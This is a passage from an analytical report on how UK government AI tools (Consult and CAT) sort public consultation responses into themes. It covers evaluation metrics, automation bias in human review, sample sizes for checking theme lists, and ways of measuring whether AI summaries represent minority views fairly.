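Organisers can also limit human bias by moving facilitators between rooms, having them log each intervention with a reason, and asking the auditor to count how often each facilitator interrupted each side. *Reason Against the Machine* mentions the option of showing participants the moderator's beliefs before the discussion. This might make people suspicious of a fair facilitator, so it makes most sense when the facilitator has already taken a public position and the organisers cannot find someone else.

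## Checking an AI summary against what people wrote

Unlike a facilitator running a session, officials who receive thousands of written responses can rarely check a summary with the people who wrote them. Two UK government tools now do much of the work of sorting such responses. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the government, built Consult for use across departments. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT).

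Both tools follow the same steps as human analysts. They list the themes found in the responses (theme generation), then mark which themes each response mentions (theme mapping). Officials get a count for each theme. People can check the list, the marks or both, and the developers have published enough measurements to show how well that checking works.

### Drawing up the themes

Consult first applies topic modelling, a family of methods that group similar texts, to every response to a question. It produces a long list of themes, condenses that into a short list and picks example responses for each theme.

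CAT uses language models throughout. Several separate runs, which the developers call analysts, process the responses in batches, in different random orders, and each run generates its own themes. Further model calls then merge duplicate themes. CAT also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that may matter for policy. It stores a written reason for each theme it creates or merges, so a reviewer can trace a final theme back to the initial themes.

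Mistakes at this stage carry through to the end. If "effects on carers" is not on the list of themes, the mapping step cannot count it, and responses about carers end up under other headings or none. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) cites an earlier study by Francis and colleagues in which a language model mapped responses to themes it had generated itself. The mapping agreed poorly with human analysts because it left out every theme the model had failed to generate.

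### Human sign-off

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scottish Government officials checked the themes for each question in a consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers.

1. The official responsible for the question read the short list, the long list and the example responses.
2. The officials discussed changes as a group. They could merge themes, split them, add new ones or reword them.
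3. An engineer made the changes, using Consult to keep the wording neutral and to find new examples.
4. The group repeated the process until everyone was satisfied.

The officials liked the first list and were happy with the last one, but they found the work exhausting. Each round was as hard as the one before. They also knew they could not edit the themes after signing them off, so they felt the list had to be perfect.

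Some of their changes depended on knowing what the government had to decide. Consult had put all "protected characteristics" (traits covered by equality law, such as age, disability and race) into one theme, and the officials gave each its own. Software cannot settle how fine the categories should be. The choice of method also needs human judgement. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used AI in four ways to analyse 63 United Nations documents and found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods.

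When officials signed off Consult's list of themes, they at first saw three example responses for each theme, and later ten. Examples can show that a theme is real and well described, but they are a poor guide to missing themes because Consult chose them to fit the existing list. CAT's procedure is better for finding gaps because its reviewers read a random sample of responses alongside the themes. They must also write a comment to justify each theme in the final list. The reviewers estimated that this work took from 45 minutes to five hours per 100 responses, and 160 minutes on average.

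### Mapping and correction

After people approve the themes, a language model marks which of them each response mentions. CAT repeats this with several models and keeps a mark only if a majority of the models made it.

In Consult's evaluations, a reviewer saw each response next to the list of themes, with the AI's choices already ticked, and changed any that looked wrong. CAT's users may check the AI's choices in a similar way but do not have to. The Department for Transport would rather they spent their time on the list of themes and on the final report, for which they reread responses to choose quotations.

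When reviewers checked CAT's ticks, they found that it had ticked some themes that a response only hinted at and had misread the sentiment of some responses. Checking only the doubtful cases would save time, but the department could not find a way to identify them. The probabilities that the model gave its answers were close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the answer was wrong. Disagreement among the models might be a better warning sign, and the department lists this as future work. For now, checking a random sample is the safest choice.

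### The F1 score

Evaluators of both tools use the F1 score to measure agreement. It combines *precision*, the share of the AI's themes that the reviewer also chose, with *recall*, the share of the reviewer's themes that the AI found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the AI finds themes A and B in a response, and the reviewer finds A, B and C. Both of the AI's themes are right, so precision is 1. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 2/3. F1 is 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. If the AI and the reviewer agree completely on a second response, that response scores 1, and the average F1 for the two is 0.9.

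The formula gives a low score to an AI that ticks every theme. If the AI ticked all 20 themes on a list when only one was right, recall would be 1 but precision would be 0.05, so F1 would be about 0.1.

F1 is the same whether the AI or the reviewer is treated as correct. Evaluators can therefore use it to compare two people without deciding which of them is right. This is useful because analysts often disagree about what a response means.

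A high average score can hide the loss of a rare view. Suppose 1% of responses mention both a common theme and a rare one, and the AI misses the rare theme every time but makes no other mistakes. Each of those responses scores 2/3, but the average for the whole consultation is still 0.997.

Raw agreement, the share of all ticks and blanks on which two labellers agree, is even easier to misread. If there are 20 themes and each response mentions two, a tool that never ticked anything would agree with the reviewer 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

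kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

We would expect a labeller that never ticks anything to reach 90% agreement by chance, so its kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

### Consult in Scotland

Six officials divided up the about 2,000 responses to the Scottish consultation and checked Consult's ticks. The average F1 score was 0.76. The officials left the ticks unchanged for 60% of responses and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

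Consult often missed relevant reasons that were not on the list of themes. It could label them "Other", but it did so only 47 times, while the reviewers used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's "No reason given" label.

Some of these cases arose because reviewers used "Other" for general negative comments or overlooked an existing theme. They later found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the "Other" responses, and concluded that they should have trusted the AI's themes more and changed fewer of them. That may be true of this list, but trusting the AI more would be risky as a general rule, because reviewers who expect it to be right may look less hard for what it has missed.

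Makinson and colleagues concluded that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, and for most questions themes did move by less than one place on average. But on the question they used as an illustration, the top two themes changed places. Consult counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B, and after correction A had 250 and B had 329. A minister who relied on the uncorrected counts to learn what people mentioned most would have got the wrong answer.

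Most of that change came from reviewers removing theme A, which the mapping had wrongly applied to 84 of the 318 responses, or about a quarter. Officials can easily fix a fault like this if someone notices it early, by rewriting the theme's description and running the mapping again. Makinson and colleagues suggest a trial mapping before sign-off, which would help reviewers spot such themes in time.

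Only one person reviewed each response, so the evaluation could not measure how well reviewers agreed with each other on this consultation. It instead compares Consult's results with an earlier, unpublished evaluation, in which two reviewers had an F1 score of 0.81 with each other and chose identical themes for 62% of responses.

### The Water Commission and the benefits consultation

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses in 2025. A UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that the AI tool Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240 and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Two groups of reviewers agreed more closely with Consult (F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82) than with each other (0.74).

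The press release adds that Consult agreed with one or both groups on almost 83% of responses, while the groups agreed with each other on 55%. This comparison gives Consult an advantage, because it could match either group. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's online list of its evaluations, provides a fairer measure, reporting that reviewers left Consult's ticks unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses.

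The largest evaluation covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to the consultation's 17 questions. In the first phase, two people independently checked 1,000 answers to each question. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and in the second phase one reviewer checked up to 5,000 answers to each question. The median check took 19 seconds.

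| Consultation | F1 between Consult and reviewers | F1 between reviewers | Consult's ticks left unchanged | Identical ticks from two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier consultation) | 60% | 62% (earlier consultation) |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 64–69% | 55% |
| Work and Pensions | 0.82 | 0.71 | 73% | 65% |

The list of themes seems to have been more complete than in Scotland. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of the benefits answers, whereas the Scottish officials added "Other" to 14% of responses. The ranking was also more stable, with themes moving half a place on average.

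Consult also mapped answers submitted through a campaign website. In the first phase, its F1 scores with the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score with each other was about 0.48. In the second phase, its score with a single reviewer was 0.86. The evaluation calls these results encouraging but does not explain why the score almost doubled. The themes may have improved, or the new reviewers may have made fewer changes. Until the reason is known, 0.86 is not a reliable measure of how well Consult handles campaign responses.

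The Incubator for AI concludes from the main results that Consult maps themes at least as well as people do. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers all started from the themes Consult had ticked. If two editors correct the same draft, each edited copy will be closer to the draft than to the other copy unless the editors make many of the same changes. In the same way, Consult can agree with each reviewer more than the reviewers agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

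If both groups in the Water Commission figures checked the same responses, most of their agreement came from leaving Consult's ticks unchanged. Both did so in about 64 + 69 − 83 = 50% of cases, and they agreed with each other in 55%, so they made the same correction in only about 5%. Consult's ticks matched neither group's final answer in 17% of cases. Both groups changed something in those cases, but they chose the same replacement less than a third of the time. To find out how well people agree without the AI, evaluators need two reviewers who start with blank forms.

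None of these departments relied on Consult alone. The Independent Water Commission (2025) had policy experts read long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one. For a smaller exercise on digital inclusion, with 800 responses, *Insights* notes that officials still had to read every response to write the full report. The official transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, also describes the tool as a first stage, after which analysts need to do further work. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans to roll it out more widely in 2027.

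### CAT's blind and live results

The Department for Transport tested CAT in two ways. In the *blind* tests, people analysed the responses without seeing CAT's work, and the department then compared their analysis with CAT's. In the *live* tests, officials working on real consultations corrected CAT's output, and the department measured how much of it they had changed.

| Measure | Blind | Live |
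|---|---|---|
| Human themes that CAT found (recall) | 75%, on 11 questions | 90%, on 32 questions |
| CAT themes that matched a human theme (precision) | 50% | 91% |
| F1 score for mapping | 0.75, on 11 questions | 0.93, on 7 questions |

The blind recall figure means that CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified. Recall ranged from 57% on the worst question to 85% on the best. The low precision is harder to interpret. Half of CAT's themes had no match on the human list, but some of these may have been valid points that the analysts had missed or thought unimportant, and others may have been invented. The department did not distinguish between the two, and it used a language model, which can also make mistakes, to decide which themes matched.

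Missing a quarter of the human themes would be serious if nobody checked the list. The department agrees that people must check it, but considers checking the mapping optional, partly because CAT reports a confidence interval for each theme. CAT calculates the interval by drawing 1,000 random resamples from the responses and measuring how much the theme's share varies across them.

That interval does not account for wrong ticks. The consultation on driving-test bookings averaged 25,600 responses per question. For a theme ticked in 20% of them, the interval would be only about half a percentage point either way, however many ticks were wrong. In Scotland, Consult overcounted theme A by 27%. An official could see a narrow interval around a badly wrong number, so at least a small check of the mapping should be compulsory.

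### Does automation bias explain the gap?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Reviewers who have it will leave some of the AI's mistakes uncorrected, so the live scores will be too high. The Department for Transport recognises a closely related risk called anchoring, in which a person's judgement stays too close to the first answer they see.

The gap between the blind and live scores fits this explanation but does not prove it. The two mapping tests used entirely different questions. People wrote the themes for the blind tests, while the live tests used corrected versions of CAT's own lists, which may be easier for CAT to apply. The department also upgraded the models during the pilots, and it thinks the upgrades probably explain some of the best live results.

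The department used a call for ideas on national transport strategy in both designs, which allows a closer comparison. CAT's recall averaged 75% on the three questions in the blind test and was 84% across 19 questions in the live one, a gap of 9 points instead of 15.

The most suggestive evidence comes from two questions for which the department also measured agreement between people. On a question from the strategy exercise, two researchers working separately had a kappa of 0.77 with each other, while CAT had a kappa of 0.60 with human coding done without seeing its answers. On a question to residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, people had a kappa of 0.75 with each other, while CAT had a kappa of 0.92 with a reviewer who had corrected its ticks. The similar agreement between people suggests that the two questions were about equally hard, yet CAT's agreement with people went from well below the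 human level to well above it when they could see its answers.

Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern comes from only one question of each kind, and the human comparisons covered only 50 responses each. On all eight of the other blind questions with a human comparison, CAT agreed with paid crowd-workers slightly better than the workers agreed with one another. The workers were much less consistent than the two researchers, though, with kappas between 0.34 and 0.54. These results support the claim that CAT matches crowd-workers, but there is much less evidence that it matches trained researchers.

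If automation bias affected the reviewers, it did so only partly. On the benefits consultation, they changed which themes were ticked on 27% of answers and added almost three themes for every one they removed, so they did notice omissions. They also spent longer on longer answers.

Some of the gap also has an innocent explanation. A response can often support more than one reasonable set of themes, so a reviewer may accept the AI's version as good enough even though they would have chosen slightly different ones. The live score measures how much reviewers change the AI's answer. An official who wants to know whether the counts are accurate should give more weight to the blind score, which measures how closely the AI matches independent work.

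### When human review fails

Governments often promise that a person will check an algorithm's output but don't test whether the person can do it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the role these policies give them, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. He argues that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

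Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans, each shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Ticking themes is a different job, but in both cases an expert sees a proposed label and decides whether to change it.

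In three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. So replacing the AI's draft with a junior colleague's might not make the reviewer more careful. It seems to matter more whether reviewers see an answer before forming their own.

### Blind samples and planted errors

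In blind review, a person makes a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing people the AI's explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. CAT's users liked its written reasons, but those reasons may offer little protection against overreliance.

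Reviewing every response blind would remove most of the time saved by using AI, but a sample is affordable. It could work like this.

1. Someone outside the review team draws 200 responses at random.
2. Reviewers tick themes on a blank form, using the approved list. Two people do the first 100 separately.
3. The team compares the AI with the reviewers, and the reviewers with each other, one theme at a time.
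4. The reviewers then see the AI's ticks, discuss the differences and record which answer they now think is right.
5. The team rewrites any theme that caused repeated mistakes, reruns the mapping and tests it on fresh responses.

Comparing one theme at a time matters because the overall F1 score can be high even when the AI codes one theme badly. If the AI ticks a theme in 10% of responses, a sample of 200 will contain about 20 such ticks. With a fault as large as the one in Scotland, about five of them would be wrong, and reviewers would probably notice. They could easily miss a smaller fault, so a theme on which the policy might depend needs a larger sample of its own.

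To test the reviewers rather than the AI, an organiser can plant errors by taking responses whose correct themes are already settled, adding or removing some theme ticks, and mixing these responses in with the rest. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also correct 30 real ones. If real errors are equally hard to spot, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 of them, so about 20 remain. The organiser should tell reviewers in advance that some errors are deliberate, and must restore the correct ticks afterwards.

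### How many responses to read

A large enough random sample can also show whether the list of themes is complete. If a share *p* of all responses mention a theme, the chance that one randomly chosen response does not mention it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* responses mentions it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing the theme at least once, a reviewer needs to read enough responses to bring this chance down to 5%.

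If a theme appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 59 has about a 4.9% chance of missing it (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049), so 59 responses are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A theme in 1% of responses requires 299, and one in 0.1% requires 2,995. The required sample is roughly 3 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the theme's share of responses. The total number of responses hardly matters unless it is small, so 59 is enough for a 5% theme whether there are 5,000 responses or 500,000.

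These figures are minimums because they assume the reviewer recognises the theme the first time it appears. A reviewer who notices it only 70% of the time needs 85 responses instead of 59, and one who adds a theme only after seeing it twice needs 93.

They also apply to one theme at a time, and the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of themes. If 15 themes each appear independently in 5% of responses, a reviewer needs to read about 111 responses to be 95% sure of seeing them all.

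### CAT's calculator

CAT's reviewers use a calculator that accounts for more details. To build it, the Department for Transport simulated 200,000 consultations that varied in the number of responses, the number of themes and how the themes were spread. In each one, it simulated a person reading a random sample and recorded whether that person found at least 95% of the themes. It then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict success from the consultation's features.

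A reviewer enters the number of responses into the calculator, along with an estimate of the number of main themes based on past consultations or on CAT's own list. In the department's example, there are 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each main theme appears in at least 5% of responses, and each response contains at most five themes. The recommended sample is 120 responses, close to the 111 from the simple formula.

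The department describes the procedure as Bayesian updating, which means starting with an estimate and revising it as evidence arrives. The calculator provides the starting estimate. If reviewers find themes that CAT missed, they keep reading until they judge that no new themes are appearing. This is sensible, but the reviewers revise the estimate by judgement rather than calculation.

Let *q* be the share of responses that contain an important point missing from the list, and suppose that before reading any responses, the reviewer considers every value of *q* from 0 to 1 equally likely. After reading *n* responses and finding such a point in *k* of them, the reviewer's updated belief about *q* is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. If the reviewer reads 120 responses and finds no missing point, there is a 95% probability that *q* is below about 2.4%. On a question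 with 25,600 responses, more than 600 people could still have made a point the list lacks.

The reviewer can estimate the number of themes from CAT's own list, even though CAT may have missed some, because that number has little effect on how many responses the reviewer needs. With 25 themes instead of 15, the simple formula gives 121 responses instead of 111. The assumption that every main theme appears in at least 5% of responses matters far more. If themes could be as rare as 1%, the reviewer would need about 566 responses. The department based the 5% threshold on a suggestion by the research company Savanta and acknowledges that the results are sensitive to it. Officials should choose the threshold themselves, according to how small a group they are willing to overlook.

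A sample small enough for reviewers to read cannot be relied on to include a point that only five of 25,000 people made. CAT's search for golden insights helps because the software processes every response. Reviewers can confirm that each point is genuine by reading the response it came from, but they cannot tell how many similar points CAT missed.

Campaign responses can also dominate a single random sample. Only 1,605 of the Water Commission's responses came through its online questionnaire, while more than 48,000 came from four campaigns. A random sample of 120 from all the responses would include about four from the questionnaire. Reviewers should therefore draw separate samples from campaign responses, other individuals and organisations, and apply the calculation to each. If a group has fewer than about 50 responses, reviewers should read them all, as CAT's users had to do in small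 consultations.

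## Measuring whether each viewpoint keeps its weight

Officials can publish an unfair summary even when their theme counts are accurate, because the person or model that turns the counts into text may give a view far more or less space than its support justifies. How much space is fair depends on the definition of fairness, and researchers use at least three.

### Three meanings of fairness

*Proportional influence* means that a view held by 20% of participants shapes about 20% of the result. A *guaranteed mention* means that the result includes every view with more than some minimum level of support. *Equal accuracy* means that the AI understands every kind of participant equally well, including people who write in a second language.

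Suppose 100 residents comment on a plan to remove parking from a high street. Seventy support it, 26 oppose it because shops would lose trade, and four say they are disabled and could not walk from the nearest car park. A ten-sentence summary that gave each view space in proportion to the number of residents who hold it would have seven sentences on the supporters, two or three on lost trade and less than half a sentence on the disabled residents, which in practice probably means none. Guaranteeing the disabled residents one sentence would give 4% of the residents 10% of the text, so the summary could no longer be proportional.

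An AI can report the correct totals of supporters and opponents and still be less accurate for one group of people than for others. If it mistakes three supporters for opponents and three opponents for supporters, the totals do not change. But if all six people write English as a second language, the AI has misunderstood that group far more often than everyone else, and checking the totals would not reveal this.

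The guaranteed mention matters most for the parking decision, because the disabled residents' problem is just as serious whether four people raise it or forty. Proportion matters more when a summary is meant to show how opinion is divided. Voting theory has a stricter version of the guarantee, called justified representation, for short lists of opinions.

### Formulas for a fair share

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) defines proportional representation as giving each group the same share of the summary as it had of the input. It also offers a looser rule, "no adverse impact", adapted from a test that US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, the fraction of each group's contributions included in the summary must be at least 80% of the fraction for the most favoured group.

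This works for large groups but not for tiny ones. If the high-street summary quotes one of the four disabled residents, it has quoted 25% of that group. It must then quote at least 20% of each other group, which means 14 supporters and six people worried about trade. That makes 21 quotations, so no selection of only ten can pass.

Other measures test whether summaries treat groups equally, regardless of the groups' size. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses two. *Equal Coverage* estimates how likely the summary is to cover each document, subtracts the average for all documents, and checks whether any group is above or below that average. *Coverage Parity* pools the same differences across many summaries. If an AI neglected supporters in half its summaries and opponents in the other half, Equal Coverage would show a problem in every summary,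 but the differences would cancel out in Coverage Parity. An auditor needs Equal Coverage to judge a single summary and Coverage Parity to find out whether a system habitually favours one side.

Whether a model is judged fair can depend on the measure. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) reports that Equal Coverage and proportional representation gave very different results for the same models. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) measured both equal and proportional treatment in summaries that 13 open models wrote of left, centre and right-wing news. Medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest ones, and all of them tended to give centrist views too little space. Instructions to be fair helped only some models. News articles differ from public comments, and these models are no longer current, but organisers should not assume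 that a more powerful model will be fairer. They should also choose their measure before seeing any scores, or they may be tempted to pick the most flattering one.

### The Habermas Machine's text-similarity analysis

Tessler and colleagues measured how much the majority and the minority in each group contributed to the Habermas Machine's statements. They used a sentence encoder, a model that turned each text into a list of 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists.

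1. They encoded every participant's opinion and every group statement.
2. For each question, they found the direction in this space of numbers that runs from "disagree" to "agree".
3. They gave each text a position score according to how far along that direction it lay.
4. They estimated which mixture of the majority's and minority's scores best matched the scores of the group statements.

For a single statement, the calculation would be:

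minority weight = (majority score − statement score) ÷ (majority score − minority score)

If the majority's average score is 1 and the minority's is 0, a statement that scores 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the initial statements was also 0.29. After participants wrote critiques, its weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than its share of the group. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the machine revises the statement in light of the objections. Participants generally preferred the revised statements, so the extra weight does not seem to have reduced support much.

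The position scores are a rough measure. Their correlation with participants' own ratings of their positions was 0.64, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. They also reduce each text to one point between agreement and disagreement, so a statement that merely called the issue difficult and praised both sides could get the right score without including any of the minority's reasons. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than the human mediators' statements did, but found no significant difference in whether they included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues add in their 2026 paper that good common ground often frames an issue in a new way, which a mixture of the original opinions cannot describe.

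The minority's extra weight in the text did not make its position more persuasive. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, so opinion moved towards the majority overall. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way.

### Guarantees for every group

An average weight of 0.29 can include some groups in which the minority had almost no influence. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, lets even a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable.

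They propose choosing only from the *proportional veto core*, the set of statements that no group can block. A group that makes up a share *g* of participants can block a statement if its members all prefer the same other statements to it, and those make up more than a share 1 − *g* of the candidates. With five participants and 32 candidates, two people can block any statement that they both rank below the same 20 others, because 20 is more than 60% of 32. One person needs to prefer 26 others, so each person can block their bottom six.

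A veto protects people from statements they strongly dislike, but does not guarantee that the chosen statement will mention their views. If the AI never drafts a statement that the minority likes, its members can only block the worst candidates. The Habermas Machine did nothing to ensure variety among the candidates beyond removing exact duplicates. Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far outside the veto core, but they used preferences that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people, so real groups might show the problem more or less often.

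### When the AI mispredicts a preference

A fair voting rule still needs accurate votes. Tessler and colleagues compare a poor prediction by the reward model to a confusing ballot paper. Such predictions may be more common for people who write in non-standard English.

A participant loses influence when the model predicts their preferences less accurately. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model correctly predicts which of two statements a participant prefers 80% of the time if they write standard English and 65% of the time if they write in a dialect. A correct prediction adds a vote for the statement the person prefers, and a wrong one adds a vote against it. The standard-English writer's ballot is therefore worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6 of a vote on average, and the dialect writer's is worth 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. The dialect writer has half the influence, although the voting rule treats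 every ballot equally, and would have none if the model's accuracy for them were 50%.

That calculation assumes that mistakes are random. If the model falls back on the most common preference whenever it fails to interpret someone's view, it will tend to count that person's vote for the other side.

The 2026 paper suggests some partial remedies. The model could account for its uncertainty about each person's views instead of relying on a single guess, use a voting method whose result a few wrong ballots cannot easily change, or ask participants to clarify their views when it is unsure. Clarifying questions seem the most promising, because the other methods have to work with what the model has already inferred.

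More varied training data should help too. The machine was trained on data from 2,110 people in the UK, among whom those over 65 were under-represented. It did well with a representative sample, but it could still predict a small group's preferences poorly. Organisers can check this by comparing the predicted rankings of the final candidates with participants' own rankings, separately for each kind of participant.

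### CAT's accuracy by demographic group

The Department for Transport tested whether CAT was equally accurate across groups of people. About 1,200 people recruited online answered three questions, giving 3,612 responses in total. They also reported their age, disability status, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. Human annotators who could not see those details marked the themes in each response. The department then calculated an F1 score for CAT on each response and used regression to see whether the scores varied with any of these characteristics.

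All the characteristics together explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Scores for people whose main language was not English were 0.01 lower, with a margin of error from roughly 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher. Scores for Asian respondents and those of mixed ethnicity were about 0.03 higher than for white respondents, but this small difference did not appear consistently across questions and measures. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reverses the finding by stating that the evaluation found CAT systematically less accurate for some groups.

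The result is reassuring for the people tested, but they were a narrow group. All had signed up for paid online studies, which requires reasonable English and some confidence with computers. Only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few to analyse separately. The human annotators may also have misread the same responses that CAT misread, and the F1 scores would stay high despite those errors.

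The department tested only theme mapping, not theme generation. It cites a 2025 study by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, which found that language models' errors in coding interviews did vary with interviewees' characteristics, though in no consistent pattern. A stronger test would use real consultation responses from people who find writing difficult, and annotators who know their dialect or first language.

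### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well summaries represent individual opinions. It covers ten questions. Half have two clear sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and half are open-ended, such as how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000. Five models then produced 750 summaries of different-sized samples of these opinions.

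Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used these ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that takes a question, an opinion and a summary, and predicts how the opinion's writer would rate the summary. They then used it to evaluate 18 models, whose average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

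To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about AI in people's lives. They asked each writer whether their opinion differed from most people's in the United States, and treated those who answered "yes" as a self-declared minority. This group's opinions had lower representativeness scores than everyone else's, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

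Those numbers look tiny, partly because of the scale. To combine ratings with comparisons, the researchers extended the original five-point scale to run from −1 to 7, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.08 is therefore 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 of a point on the original scale, which is big enough to matter in a policy summary. A gap of 0.02 is 0.16 of a point.

### People who feel outnumbered and texts that are unusual

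The researchers also used software to look for unusual opinions. They converted each text into numbers with a sentence encoder and grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic. Within each group, they selected the 10% of texts that were most isolated from their neighbours. The average gap for these opinions was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they repeated the analysis on all ten questions, the gap averaged 0.036 and appeared for every model.

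As a control, the researchers selected the same number of opinions at random. The gap fell to about 0.001, so the original gap did not arise simply from comparing a small group with a large one.

Of the participants who said they were in a minority or wrote unusual texts, fewer than 10% did both. One person who wanted more data on tariffs felt outnumbered but had written something quite typical. Another gave an unusual answer, about using AI to help brew kombucha, but did not claim to be in a minority. An auditor who looks only for unusual texts will therefore miss most of the people who think their view is unpopular. Asking participants directly takes one extra question on the form.

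Whether the gap is unfair depends on the purpose of the summary. Under proportional influence, a rare opinion should get less space, and few officials need to know about the opinion on kombucha. The gap is more worrying when the missing point could affect the decision, as the disabled residents' objection could.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap real participants would notice, because DeliberationJudge produced the scores. Self-declared minorities often wrote hesitantly, and the judge may give low scores to any summary paired with a vague or odd opinion. The random control cannot rule this out, because randomly chosen opinions are no vaguer or odder than the rest. The researchers could find out by asking the self-declared minority to rate the summaries.

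The newest models tested were GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. The gap on unusual opinions was similar across all 18 models, from 0.031 to 0.040, even though some were far more capable than others. This gives little reason to expect that later models will close the gap without a deliberate effort, but they would have to be tested to find out.

### Whether the order of opinions matters

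In the paper's introduction, the researchers say they identified order bias, meaning that a summary may favour opinions from a particular part of the input. Enríquez and colleagues repeat the claim. But the experiment in the paper's appendix found no such bias. The researchers gave GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-30B either 500 or 1,000 comments on the tariff and AI questions, then compared representativeness scores for opinions at different places in the list. The scores rose and fell with no consistent pattern. Huang and colleagues also found no significant effect of order in their news summaries.

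Two models and two questions are not enough to rule out the risk for every system. Organisers can check their own system by shuffling the contributions and running the summary again.

### Can an AI judge carry out the audit?

Auditors would save a lot of time if they could ask a language model whether a summary represents each participant. The DeliberationBank researchers gave ordinary models the same instructions as the human raters and compared their answers. The correlations never exceeded 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. DeliberationJudge, a model trained on the human ratings, reached 0.47 for representativeness on questions like those in its training data. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation fell to 0.20, which means it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how people ranked the summaries. GPT-4.1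 trained on the same ratings showed a similar drop, from 0.29 to 0.16.

Some of the disagreement may come from the human ratings. Only one person rated each pairing of an opinion and a summary, so it is unknown how closely two raters would have agreed. Averaging over many opinions cancels out some of the errors. When DeliberationJudge ranked five models by representativeness, its ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but five models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

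An automated judge can therefore help an auditor choose between two systems or decide which summaries to read first. It should not be the only evidence that a particular group got a fair hearing. Before using it on a new question, the auditor should collect human ratings on that question and compare them with the judge's. A hundred ratings would be too few, because at that sample size a correlation of 0.20 is barely distinguishable from zero.

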